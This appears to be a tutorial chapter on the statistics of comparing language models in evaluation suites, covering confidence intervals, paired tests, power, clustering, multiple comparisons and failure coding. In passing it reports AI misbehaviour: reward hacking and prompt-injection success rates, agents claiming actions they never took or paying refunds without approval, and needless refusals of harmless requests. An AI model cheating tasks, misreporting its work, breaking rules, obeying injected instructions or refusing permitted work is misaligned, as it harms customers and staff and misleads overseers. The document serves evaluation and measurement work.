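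Removing a faulty scenario is easier than repairing it, because the evaluator can drop it from every model's results without rerunning anything. Suppose ten of the agent tasks are faulty, and A passed two of them while B passed six. Without them, A has 158 passes out of 190 (83%) and B has 144 (76%), so A's lead grows from five points to seven. But removal also shrinks the suite, and if most of the faulty tasks are in one category, that category counts for less in the overall pass rate.

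If the evaluator wants to repair or replace scenarios, there are several ways to limit the damage.

| Approach | Leakage and tuning | Saturation | Comparison with earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private scenarios | Slows both | Doesn't help | Works while the suite stays the same |
| Dated versions, with all models rerun | Can replace exposed scenarios | Can add harder scenarios | Only for models that are still available |
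| Anchor scenarios kept across versions | Anchors remain exposed | Anchors can become too easy | Works on the shared scenarios |
| Suites redrawn for each run | Resists both while the bank is private | Needs harder questions in the bank | Averages only, not case by case |

**Private scenarios** make leakage and tuning less likely, but outsiders can't check them for faults. OpenAI's audits were possible because it could read the problems and their tests. One compromise is to publish a few sample scenarios and let an independent reviewer inspect the rest.

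**Dated versions** give the cleanest comparison if you run every model on the new version. If version 2 replaces 40 of the 200 scenarios, A and B each need only 40 new responses. Their stored responses to the other 160 remain usable, provided that the judge and the test conditions haven't changed. But if A's provider has retired it, A can't produce the new responses, so it can't get a score on version 2.

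**Anchor scenarios** are the scenarios that stay the same from one version to the next, here the remaining 160. The evaluator can compare a new model C with the retired A on these alone. The evaluator can also estimate C's score on version 1 using a model that was tested on both versions. Suppose B scored 75% on version 1 and 69% on version 2, a drop of six points. If C scores 76% on version 2, adding six points gives an estimated 82% on version 1, slightly ahead of A's 80%. This estimate assumes that version 2 is also six points harder for C, which may be wrong if the replacement scenarios happen to cover B's weaknesses. Comparing C with A directly on the anchor scenarios avoids that assumption.

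Anchors are the oldest scenarios in the suite, so they have had the most time to leak. Comparing them with new scenarios of the same kind can reveal leakage. If model A passes 80% of both groups, but model C passes 90% of the anchors and only 75% of the new scenarios, C has probably benefited from leakage or tuning.

**Redrawn suites** avoid reusing the same test. Zhang and colleagues followed nearly 60 models over 30 months with a bank that grew to more than 220,000 exam questions in Chinese. For each test, their software draws 1,000 questions, about 100 from each of ten academic disciplines, and keeps the mix of question types roughly the same. GPT-4o grades each answer from 0 to 3, and a model's score is its share of the maximum points. Each model takes at least three tests.

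The ranking stayed the same when the researchers drew new samples of 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 questions, which is good evidence that a large question bank can support fresh tests. To reduce the effect of an easy or hard draw, they also report each model's score as a percentage of a reference model's score, using Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro as the reference. But in their main table they divide every score by the same number, 93.67, which only rescales the scores and cannot correct for differences between draws.

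If each model gets different questions, the evaluator can't compare the models case by case. Giving the same new test to all the models being compared avoids this. The method also needs a large supply of similar questions. Zhang and colleagues started with about 78,000 exam questions and used a language model to create variants, for example by turning one multiple-choice question into several fill-in-the-blank questions. Agent tasks with their own tools and databases are much harder to produce at that scale. Zhang and colleagues have released their whole question bank, so future models may train on it.

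For A and B, a bank of thousands of scenarios is unrealistic. The evaluator could keep the 200 scenarios private, replace a few of the oldest in each dated version, and run every available model on the replacements. This gradual replacement would limit each scenario's exposure while leaving enough shared scenarios to compare each version with the one before.

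## How many scenarios does it take to tell two models apart?

Model A passed 160 of 200 scenarios and model B passed 150. Another 200 scenarios of the same kind would have given different totals, and B might have come out ahead. To tell whether A's lead reflects a real difference between the models, the evaluator has to work out how much such totals vary by chance.

### The margin of error on a pass rate

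The *standard error* of a pass rate is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar scenarios. For a pass rate p on n scenarios, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points for A and 3.1 for B. A *95% confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate, so A's runs from 74.5% to 85.5% and B's from 69% to 81%. If many evaluators each wrote a suite of this kind and calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

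*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) justifies these formulas by treating a suite as a random draw from a much larger population of unseen questions. Someone made up the A and B scenarios rather than drawing them at random, so the interval can't account for kinds of request that the writer never thought of.

To compare the models, the evaluator needs an interval for the gap between them. If A and B had answered different scenarios, the standard error of the gap would be √(2.8² + 3.1²), or 4.2 points. The 95% interval, at ±8.2 points, would run from B ahead by 3 to A ahead by 13.

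### Comparing the models scenario by scenario

A and B answered the same scenarios, so the evaluator can do better than this. The table shows how their results line up.

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 130 | 30 |
| A fails | 20 | 20 |

Each scenario scores +1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes and 0 if they get the same result. The average score is the gap between the models, 0.05. The variance of a single score is the share of scenarios on which the models disagree minus the square of the gap, or 0.25 − 0.05² = 0.2475. The standard error of the average is √(0.2475 / 200), about 3.5 points, and the interval shrinks from ±8.2 to ±6.9 points.

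The paired interval is narrower because some scenarios are hard for both models and others are easy for both. If a suite contains many hard scenarios, both pass rates fall and the gap changes less. Pairing helps more when the two models' results are more strongly correlated. The correlation between A and B is only 0.29, so the improvement here is modest. Miller recommends the paired method wherever the evaluator has results for each question, since it adds precision without requiring more data.

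Even the paired interval runs from −1.9 to +11.9 points, so it doesn't rule out that B is slightly better. *McNemar's test* checks for a difference using only the 50 scenarios on which the models disagree. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. Fifty tosses would split 30 to 20 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 20% of the time, so the exact version of the test gives a p of about 0.20, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. A would have needed to win at least 33 of the 50 disagreements to get below that threshold.

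A p-value of 0.20 doesn't show that A and B are equally good. The interval also includes a lead for A of more than ten points, so the suite is too small to determine whether A is better.

### How many scenarios would be enough?

*Power* is the chance that a test will detect a gap that really exists. For 80% power at the 0.05 threshold, Miller's formula for the number of scenarios reduces to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / gap²

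when each model answers each scenario once. With the variance of 0.2475 and a gap of 0.05, n is about 780. If the two models answered different scenarios, each would need about 1,090.

The number depends heavily on the size of the gap and on how often the models disagree.

| True gap | Models disagree on 15% | Models disagree on 25% | Models disagree on 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 110 | 190 | 270 |
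| 5 points | 460 | 780 | 1,090 |
| 2.5 points | 1,880 | 3,130 | 4,390 |

Halving the gap between two models roughly quadruples the number of scenarios needed to detect it. The 200 scenarios in the A and B suite are about enough to detect a ten-point gap. If the true gap is five points, they will detect it less than a third of the time. A significant result would also overstate that gap, because with 50 disagreements only a measured gap of eight points or more is significant.

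Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a three-point gap takes 969. The example uses a variance of 1/9, but its assumptions imply 1/12, and correcting this arithmetic slip lowers the number to about 730. The advice still seems reasonable for closely matched models.

The evaluator doesn't know before the run how often the models will disagree, but can estimate the variance of the gap with a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025). Wang compared many pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers, mostly in maths and coding, and found that this variance is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's accuracy. For pass rates of 75% to 80%, this gives 0.16 to 0.19, so 500 to 600 scenarios would detect a five-point gap. A and B need more because they fail in different categories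 and so disagree more often than most pairs of models.

### Near-copies count for less

New scenarios add more information than copies of existing ones with the names and amounts changed, because a model that passes one version of a scenario will probably pass the others. An evaluator who needs 780 scenarios would therefore learn less from writing four versions of each of the existing 200 than from writing new ones.

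Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems made from templates by changing the names and numbers. A small maths model answered the problems, and Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100. The standard deviation of the model's score across draws was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set had ten problems from each of ten templates.

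The usual confidence interval doesn't reflect the number of templates, because its formula includes only the number of problems. The interval was about 13.5 points wide with either 100 templates or ten, but it contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 and only 51% of the time with ten.

The *design effect* measures how much near-copies increase the variance:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of versions of each scenario, and ρ is the correlation between results on versions of the same scenario. Dividing the total number of versions by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent scenarios. In Qiu's data ρ was 0.74, so ten versions of each of ten templates were equivalent to about 13 independent problems. At that correlation, doubling the versions from five to ten reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

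Scenarios can also be related without being copies. The coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects. The typical correlation between tasks from the same project was about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two projects still gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

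In a comparison of two models, ρ is the correlation between the *differences* in their results. Suppose the suite used to compare A and B had 40 situations in five versions each, with ρ = 0.5. The design effect would be 3, so the 200 scenarios would give as much information as 67 independent ones, and the interval for the gap would widen from ±6.9 to ±11.9 points.

*Clustered standard errors*, which Miller recommends for related questions, estimate this effect from the results themselves. They work poorly when a suite has only a few groups. Qiu tried a similar method that resamples whole groups. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% of the time with two software projects. Estimating ρ from other results and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect raised this to between 93% and 98%. An evaluator who has already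 run several models on a suite can use those results to estimate ρ.

### What repeated runs and repeated grading can do

A model may pass a scenario on one run and fail it on the next. Part of the variance of 0.2475 comes from this, and part comes from which scenarios happen to be in the suite. Averaging K runs of each model on every scenario divides the first part by K but leaves the second unchanged.

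Suppose each part accounts for half the variance. Five runs of each model would narrow the interval from ±6.9 to ±5.3 points, and no number of runs would get it below ±4.9. Five runs on 200 scenarios take 1,000 responses per model. One run on each of 1,000 different scenarios would take the same number of responses and give ±3.1. Repeated runs are still useful when new scenarios take a lot of work to write, but the evaluator needs to average each scenario's runs before calculating the standard error, because treating the 1,000 responses as independent would greatly overstate the result's precision.

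The benefit of repeated runs depends on the models and the test. Wang found that at ordinary temperatures, run-to-run noise is usually the larger part of the variance when comparing two models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, the smallest difference that an unpaired comparison of typical models could detect was about 12 points. Pairing reduced this to 8, and pairing combined with averaging many runs reduced it to between 2 and 4. Those figures may not apply to a behavioural suite, where a model might refuse the same request every time.

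Lowering the temperature also makes a model's answers more repeatable, but Miller advises against it unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that setting. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature 0 it always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The run-to-run noise disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang found a similar effect on the coding test CRUXEval. Lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 reduced the noise between runs but increased the noise between questions, leaving the total about the same.

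Repeated grading reduces a different part of the noise. For a suite with n scenarios, m responses to each and K judges grading every response, Zhu and colleagues give the variance of one model's average score as

σ_α²/n + σ_β²/(nm) + σ_ε²/(nmK) + judge bias

Here σ_α² is the variance between scenarios, and σ_β² and σ_ε² are again the variance between responses and the remaining noise. More scenarios reduce all three terms. More responses per scenario reduce the second and third, and grading each response more times reduces only the third. Calling the same judge again removes only the random part of its errors.

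The sizes of these terms vary by suite. On MT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a variance of 0.39 between scenarios and close to zero between its responses to the same scenario, so repeated runs would have added almost no precision. On MindEval, where every scenario tests the same counselling skills, Qwen 2.5 7B's responses varied more between runs (0.100) than between scenarios (0.034).

### These scenarios, or all the situations they stand for?

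If the evaluator cares only about these 200 scenarios, the choice of scenarios adds no error. Run-to-run noise is then the only uncertainty, and repeated runs can reduce it almost to nothing. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider population of similar questions. In its tests of 22 models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

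This could easily happen with A and B. Suppose again that half the variance comes from the runs, and that A is still five points ahead after five runs of each model. The interval for these 200 scenarios is ±2.2 points, so A is clearly better on them. The interval for the wider population of scenarios is ±5.3 points, so B could still be the better model there.

The person choosing an assistant cares about the wider population of messages, because customers won't send these exact 200. Benchmark accuracy is the right measure when the scenarios themselves are the requirement, such as a fixed list of refund cases the assistant must handle correctly.

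NIST also describes a more elaborate method, a *generalized linear mixed model*, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. It often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy in NIST's tests, but it depends on more assumptions about the data.

### When the suite is small

The intervals so far rely on the *normal approximation*, which assumes that the average of many results follows a bell curve. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the approximation on simulated evaluations with known pass rates. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with smaller samples. Intervals for the gap between two models were also too narrow, even with pairing. *Bootstrap* intervals, which come from resampling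 the results, were too narrow as well.

The approximation fails most obviously when a model passes everything. A passed all 50 harmful requests, which gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. The *Wilson interval*, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For A's 50 passes it gives 93% to 100%, so A might still comply with as many as 7% of such requests. For A's overall 160 passes it gives 74% to 85%, almost the same as the normal approximation.

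They also recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts with every pass rate equally likely and is then updated with the results. After S passes and F fails, the estimate follows a Beta(S + 1, F + 1) distribution, and the interval covers its middle 95%. Miller accepts the normal approximation when the number of questions is large, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands. There is little reason to use the normal approximation on a small suite, since the alternatives are just as easy to calculate.

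Some suites are much smaller than the A and B suite. Of the ten in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, most had fewer than 20 cases and the smallest had nine, so each case in it changes the pass rate by 11 points. An agent that passed eight of the nine would have a Wilson interval from 56% to 98%. The paper's results come from single runs, with no claim of statistical significance. The justification given is that a rerun typically changed the result by at most one case. That is good evidence of low run-to-run noise, but it doesn't show how the agent would do on nine other cases.

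McNemar's exact test is still valid on a small suite, but it can't reach the 0.05 threshold unless the models disagree on at least six scenarios. On a nine-scenario suite, one model would have to win at least six scenarios and lose none, or win eight and lose one.

### Testing many categories and many models

At a threshold of 0.05, a test on two equally good models gives a false finding up to 5% of the time. If A and B were equally good in all four categories and the evaluator tested each one, the chance of at least one false finding would be as high as 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. Comparing every pair of ten equally good models takes 45 tests and could produce about two false findings on average. Testing every pair in each category takes 180 tests and could produce an average of nine.

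The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so with four categories each p-value has to be below 0.0125. *Holm's method* gives the same protection but misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. If the four p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.40, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, while the first two are significant under Holm.

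The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false findings among all findings, instead of the chance of having any. In its usual form, the evaluator finds the largest p-value below its rank times 0.05/4 and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as findings. Here that gives three findings, because 0.03 is below 3 × 0.0125. The method suits a first search for differences that the evaluator will check on new scenarios. Holm is safer if a single false finding could decide which model to buy.

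Correcting for multiple comparisons also raises the number of scenarios needed. With Bonferroni across 45 pairs, detecting a five-point gap with 80% power takes about 1,670 scenarios instead of 780. An evaluator can limit this increase by choosing a few important comparisons before seeing the results. An evaluator who looks at all four categories and then tests only the most striking one still has to correct for all four.

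Large differences remain statistically significant after any of these corrections. On harmful requests, A passed 15 scenarios that B failed and B passed none that A failed, which gives a p-value of about 0.00006 (see "What can a single pass rate hide?").

### More scenarios don't remove the judge's bias

The standard error includes the judge's random mistakes, because they make the verdicts vary, but not a consistent tendency to underrate one model. In the earlier example, the judge wrongly failed more of B's good answers than of A's, so A scored five points higher even though B was really 4.6 points better. With 20,000 scenarios, the interval around A's apparent lead would shrink to ±0.7 points, and the evaluator would wrongly be almost certain that A was better.

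## What can a single pass rate hide?

Model A's overall lead of five points could be due to chance, but the gaps within three of the four categories are far too large for chance to explain. The table shows each model's pass rate, how many scenarios only one model passed, and the p-value from McNemar's exact test.

| Category (50 scenarios each) | Model A | Model B | Only A passed | Only B passed | p |
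|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests to decline | 100% | 70% | 15 | 0 | 0.00006 |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | 60% | 96% | 0 | 18 | 0.000008 |
| Pressure to endorse a false claim | 90% | 64% | 13 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| Agent tasks with a rule to keep | 70% | 70% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 80% | 75% | 30 | 20 | 0.20 |

All three gaps remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They partly cancel in the total, because A is ahead by 28 scenarios across two categories and B is ahead by 18 in a third.

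Model A's perfect score on harmful requests is less impressive given its 60% on the harmless ones. A model that refused everything would also pass all 50 harmful requests and fail all 50 harmless ones. Grynets and colleagues guard against this kind of problem with a *null-agent check*, which measures the score an agent can get without doing any useful work.

Suppose A fails on harmless requests only by refusing, and B fails on harmful requests only by helping. A refuses 100% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones, a difference of 60 points. B refuses 70% of harmful requests and 4% of harmless ones, a difference of 66 points. The two models are about equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but A refuses much more readily. A system prompt that made A less cautious might bring its results closer to B's.

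### How much should each category count?

An overall pass rate is a weighted average of the category pass rates. Each category counts for 25% here only because the evaluator wrote 50 scenarios for each. With other weights, A's lead in percentage points is

30 × w₁ − 36 × w₂ + 26 × w₃ + 0 × w₄

where the four weights add up to 1 and follow the order of the table. The choice of weights can change which model comes first.

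| Weights | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 80% | 75% |
| Double weight on harmful requests | 84% | 74% |
| 70% on harmless requests that look harmful, 10% on each other category | 68% | 88% |

If the other three categories share the remaining weight equally, B overtakes A once the harmless requests count for more than about 34%.

One sensible way to set the weights is to estimate how often each situation will come up and how bad a failure would be. Suppose that out of every 10,000 messages to the assistant, 10 are harmful requests and 200 are harmless requests that look harmful. A would refuse 80 of the harmless ones and help with none of the harmful ones. B would refuse 8 of the harmless ones and help with 3 of the harmful ones. Choosing B therefore avoids 72 needless refusals but adds three harmful answers. On these two categories alone, A is the better choice if one harmful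 answer is worse than 24 needless refusals. The test results can't settle whether it is, so the person choosing the assistant has to decide.

### Leading in every category but trailing overall

If one model has a higher pass rate than another in every category of the same complete suite, it also has the higher overall pass rate. This holds for any category weights that are the same for both models. But if some of one model's runs are missing, the categories no longer have the same weights for both.

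Suppose a third model, C, passes one more scenario than B in every category, for a total of 154 out of 200. An outage then erases 20 of C's runs on harmless requests, all of them passes, and the evaluator drops them.

| Category | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests to decline | 35 of 50 (70%) | 36 of 50 (72%) |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | 48 of 50 (96%) | 29 of 30 (97%) |
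| Pressure to endorse a false claim | 32 of 50 (64%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |
| Agent tasks with a rule to keep | 35 of 50 (70%) | 36 of 50 (72%) |
| Total | 150 of 200 (75.0%) | 134 of 180 (74.4%) |

C still leads in every category but now trails overall. This is *Simpson's paradox*, in which a difference that appears in every group reverses in the combined data. It happens here because C is missing runs from its easiest category, so the harder categories count for more in its overall pass rate.

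Rerunning the missing scenarios is the best remedy (see "Do all the models sit the same test?"). If that isn't possible, the evaluator can average the four category rates with equal weights, which gives C 76.7% and B 75%. This assumes that C would have done about as well on the missing scenarios as on the other 30 in that category.

### Separate scores for risk and over-refusal

Some safety benchmarks report two scores so that a model can't do well just by refusing. Scale AI's *Fortress* describes a benchmark of this kind, with more than 1,000 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime. Each has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic. For example, one prompt might ask for a plan to carry out a crime, and its counterpart might ask for a historical account of that crime.

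Experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each adversarial prompt about whether the response gives usable help. Three judges (o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answer each question, and the majority decides. A response's harm score is the percentage of questions answered "yes", and a model's *average risk score* is the mean over all adversarial prompts. The *over-refusal score* is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refuses, according to GPT-4o mini. Lower is better for both.

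| Model | Average risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.37 | 5.04 |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89 |
| o3-mini | 30.05 | 5.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

These are older models, and the lowest risk score on the leaderboard is now 8.24. The top and bottom rows show the expected trade-off, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet refusing often and DeepSeek R1 hardly ever. The trade-off isn't fixed, though, because Claude 3.5 Haiku refused more than twice as many harmless prompts as o3-mini at almost the same risk score.

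Scale AI ranks the models by risk alone and shows over-refusal next to the ranking. Someone who looks only at the ranking would prefer Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o3, even though Claude refused about one in five harmless prompts. The newer Artificial Analysis Safety Index also tests harmful and legitimate requests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026).

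### Rankings that differ by hazard

Safety covers more than refusals, and a model can do well on one hazard and badly on another. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, has 17 separate benchmarks. One measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. Another measures *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

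OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, 0.8%. The news site iAfrica, drawing on TechCrunch, puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. The rate was far higher for xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). Two other Google models did best on prompt injection. Attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, but 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

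So which developer does best depends on the hazard. But the Google model with the high cheating rate isn't one of the two that resisted prompt injection best, so these figures don't show that any one model does very well on one hazard and very badly on the other. Rankings can also agree across hazards, as they do for reward hacking, chemical misuse and biological misuse, where GPT-6.2 Astra did better than GPT-6.2 Sol, and Sol did better than Gemini 4 Neon.

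Averaging the 17 benchmarks into one safety score would be a mistake, because they measure different things. The misuse results give the chance that a safeguard breaks in one attempt, the prompt-injection results allow 15 attacks, and the reward-hacking results give the share of runs in which the agent cheated. The models also haven't all taken the same tests. Gray Swan lists 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Gemini 4 Neon, so a plain average would have the same problem as model C's total.

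### A customer-support study with five judges

In October 2026, Laskar, Singh and colleagues at the business communications company Dialpad published *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, a comparison that closely resembles the one between A and B. They tested 17 models on 500 fixed scenarios. Each model played a support agent that had to follow a company procedure and use tools.

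The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the procedures that human agents had followed in about 350,000 real support transcripts. Filtering and expert review left 80 procedures, from which the researchers generated 1,800 candidate scenarios. GPT-5.5 then produced a conversation for each scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations, and the researchers kept the best 500 in which GPT-5.5 had succeeded. Requiring GPT-5.5 to succeed removes impossible scenarios, but it may favour models that work similarly to GPT-5.5, such as GPT-5.4.

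In the test, Gemma 4 31B played the customer for every model, and a language model simulated the tools' replies. A program checked that the agent had called every required tool, recovered from any call to an unavailable tool, and ended the conversation. Five judges then graded each transcript without knowing which model had produced it.

The judges didn't decide directly whether a transcript passed. They recorded whether the agent had completed the task and whether it had claimed an action it never took, and they gave five scores from 1 to 5. Code then awarded a pass only if all of these conditions were true:

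- The conversation ended in success, an appropriate transfer to a person, or an appropriate finding that the request was out of scope.
- The agent scored at least 4 for following the procedure and at least 4 for respecting its restrictions.
- The agent hadn't invented an action.
- The transcript had no serious failure in the program's checks.

The table shows the results for eight of the models. GPT-5.5 was usually the strictest judge and Gemma 4 31B the most lenient.

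| Model | Program's checks | GPT-5.5 as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge | Mean of five judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.6% | 33.8% | 58.6% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 90.0% | 26.8% | 52.0% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.4% | 25.0% | 50.6% | 35.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.6% | 22.6% | 49.0% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5 | 78.0% | 13.0% | 35.6% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.8% | 14.6% | 31.2% | 21.6% |
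| Ministral 8B | 86.8% | 6.6% | 17.0% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.0% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 2.5% |

The top four models and their order were the same with every judge, and Qwen3-1.7B always came last. The order in the middle varied more, with GPT-5 placing anywhere from fifth to seventh. But the pass rates depended heavily on the judge. GPT-5.4 passed about a third of the scenarios with one judge and well over half with another, so "GPT-5.4 handles 45% of support cases" would be a poor summary.

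On average, two judges gave the same verdict on 84.2% of transcripts, with a mean kappa of 0.524. The study has no human labels, so we can't tell which judge was right. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave pass rates within about three points of each other for 15 of the 17 models. The exceptions were GPT-5 itself, which got 22.6% from GPT-5 and 13.0% from GPT-5.5, and GPT-5 mini, which got 9.8% and 4.0%. Self-preference by GPT-5 would explain these gaps, but GPT-5.5 may also have been too harsh on both models.

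Ministral 8B's rank depended heavily on what counted as a pass. It tied for third place in the program's checks but came 13th according to the judges. It usually called the right tools and finished the conversation, which was enough to pass the program's checks. The judges also considered whether it had followed the procedure and solved the customer's problem. It ranked above Gemini 2.5 Flash in the program's checks, even though Gemini 2.5 Flash passed more than three times as many scenarios according to the judges.

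Laskar and colleagues use the average scores to explain why GPT-5.4 nano passed more scenarios than Qwen3.5-9B (26.6% versus 21.6%). Nano scored higher on communication (3.51 versus 2.86) and efficiency (2.79 versus 2.49), while Qwen was slightly ahead on tool use. But communication and efficiency aren't conditions for a pass, so they can't directly explain the gap. Nano's higher scores for following the procedure and respecting restrictions are a better explanation.

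Two models can also have nearly the same pass rate but different average scores. Qwen3-14B averaged higher than Qwen3.5-4B in all five areas (3.42 against 2.56 for communication, for example), but their pass rates were 14.4% and 14.5%. A transcript has to meet every condition to pass, so higher scores don't raise the pass rate if they are in transcripts that still fail or in areas that don't count toward passing.

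### Failing the same scenarios for different reasons

A category describes the situation the evaluator gives a model, while a *failure mode* describes what the model does wrong in it. A and B failed 13 of the same agent tasks, and each failed two more that the other passed, so they look almost identical even when compared scenario by scenario. Suppose someone reads all 30 failed transcripts and finds the following.

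| Failure mode | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused or handed over a task it could have done | 9 | 1 |
| Broke the rule, for example by paying a refund without approval | 1 | 8 |
| Claimed an action it hadn't taken | 1 | 4 |
| Left the task unfinished | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 15 |

A's failures mostly create extra work for the staff, while B's cost money and mislead customers. The company could have its payment system block unapproved refunds, which would stop many of B's failures but none of A's.

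In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of questions they were uncertain about, as Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often but also made up more facts. If only correct answers pass, the pass rate hides this difference, because refusals and invented answers both count as failures. In a medical or legal assistant, an invented answer is usually much worse than a refusal.

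The same thing happens among tool-using agents. Bandi and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had pass rates within a point of each other on MCP-Atlas, but stopping too early accounted for 3.8% of Claude's diagnosed failures and 42.8% of Gemini's.

### How failures get their codes

Assigning each failure to a mode is called *coding*. The evaluator first writes a list of modes with a definition and an example for each, ideally using failures from a trial run. Two people then code each failure separately, without knowing which model produced it, and settle their disagreements afterwards. Their kappa before they do so shows how clear the definitions are. If there are too many failures to read, a language model can code them, but the evaluator should check its codes against human ones, as with pass/fail verdicts.

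Before attributing a failure to the model, the coder should check that it is real. Grynets and colleagues recommend diagnosing the measuring instrument before the system. A faulty pass criterion, a broken tool or a wrong verdict can look like a model failure, and these cases need their own code.

The coder also needs evidence of what the agent did, because the agent's own report may be wrong. When the EPAM researchers checked 216 pieces of migrated database code against the original database, they could show that only 108 were correct, fewer than the system had reported as successful. Their testbed for support agents therefore separately counts how often an agent claims success without any visible effect.

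Many failures fit more than one mode. If B pays a refund without approval and then tells the customer that a manager approved it, it has broken the rule and made a false claim. The evaluator can code only the first serious error, so that the codes add up to the number of failures, or allow several codes per failure, which keeps more information. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* takes the second approach. It collects 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving, and a language model sorts them into overlapping categories. In the published categories, each report has about 1.4 labels on average.

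The second most common label in that collection is "other misalignment", which is on 43.1% of reports. When a leftover category is that large, the list of modes needs to be more specific. The site publishes only reports that the classifier labelled with at least 0.9 confidence, but a confident classifier can still be wrong, and nobody has verified the reports themselves.

Coding failures by type is probably less reliable than deciding whether a response passes, since the coder has to choose between several categories and often guess at a cause. Small differences between models therefore mean little. If two coders disagree on three of A's 15 failures, that could explain the difference between four and two unfinished tasks, but not the difference between nine needless refusals for A and one for B.

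### How bad are the failures?

A pass rate also counts a trivial failure the same as a disastrous one. B's 15 failures on harmful requests might all repeat facts from an encyclopedia, or they might include three sets of working instructions for a weapon. The simplest way to show this is a severity scale with a few defined levels. Reward Hacking in the Wild uses four, based on the damage done:

| Severity | Meaning | Share of reports |
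|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No real damage | 40.7% |
| Minor | Recoverable loss | 38.1% |
| Significant | Real cost to recover | 17.1% |
| Severe | Irreversible or critical harm | 3.4% |

(The remaining 0.7% have no rating.) These shares describe what users chose to report, so they don't show how often agents cause severe harm.

A graded score, such as FORTRESS's risk score, can separate a response that gives a little usable help from one that gives a lot. But its average has the same weakness as a pass rate. An average of 25 could mean that every response scored 25, or that one in four scored 100 and the rest scored 0. The second pattern is probably more dangerous, because a partial answer may be no use to an attacker. The scoring also counts every question equally, even if one covers the step that matters most.

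For A and B, failures are better reported as a count at each severity level than as one combined score. Combining them would again require someone to decide how many minor failures equal a severe one. A company may also decide that one severe failure rules a model out. The suite can show that a model fails severely, but it can't show that the model never will. A model with no severe failures on 200 independent scenarios could still have a true severe failure rate of about 1.5%, and ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 scenarios with no severe failures.

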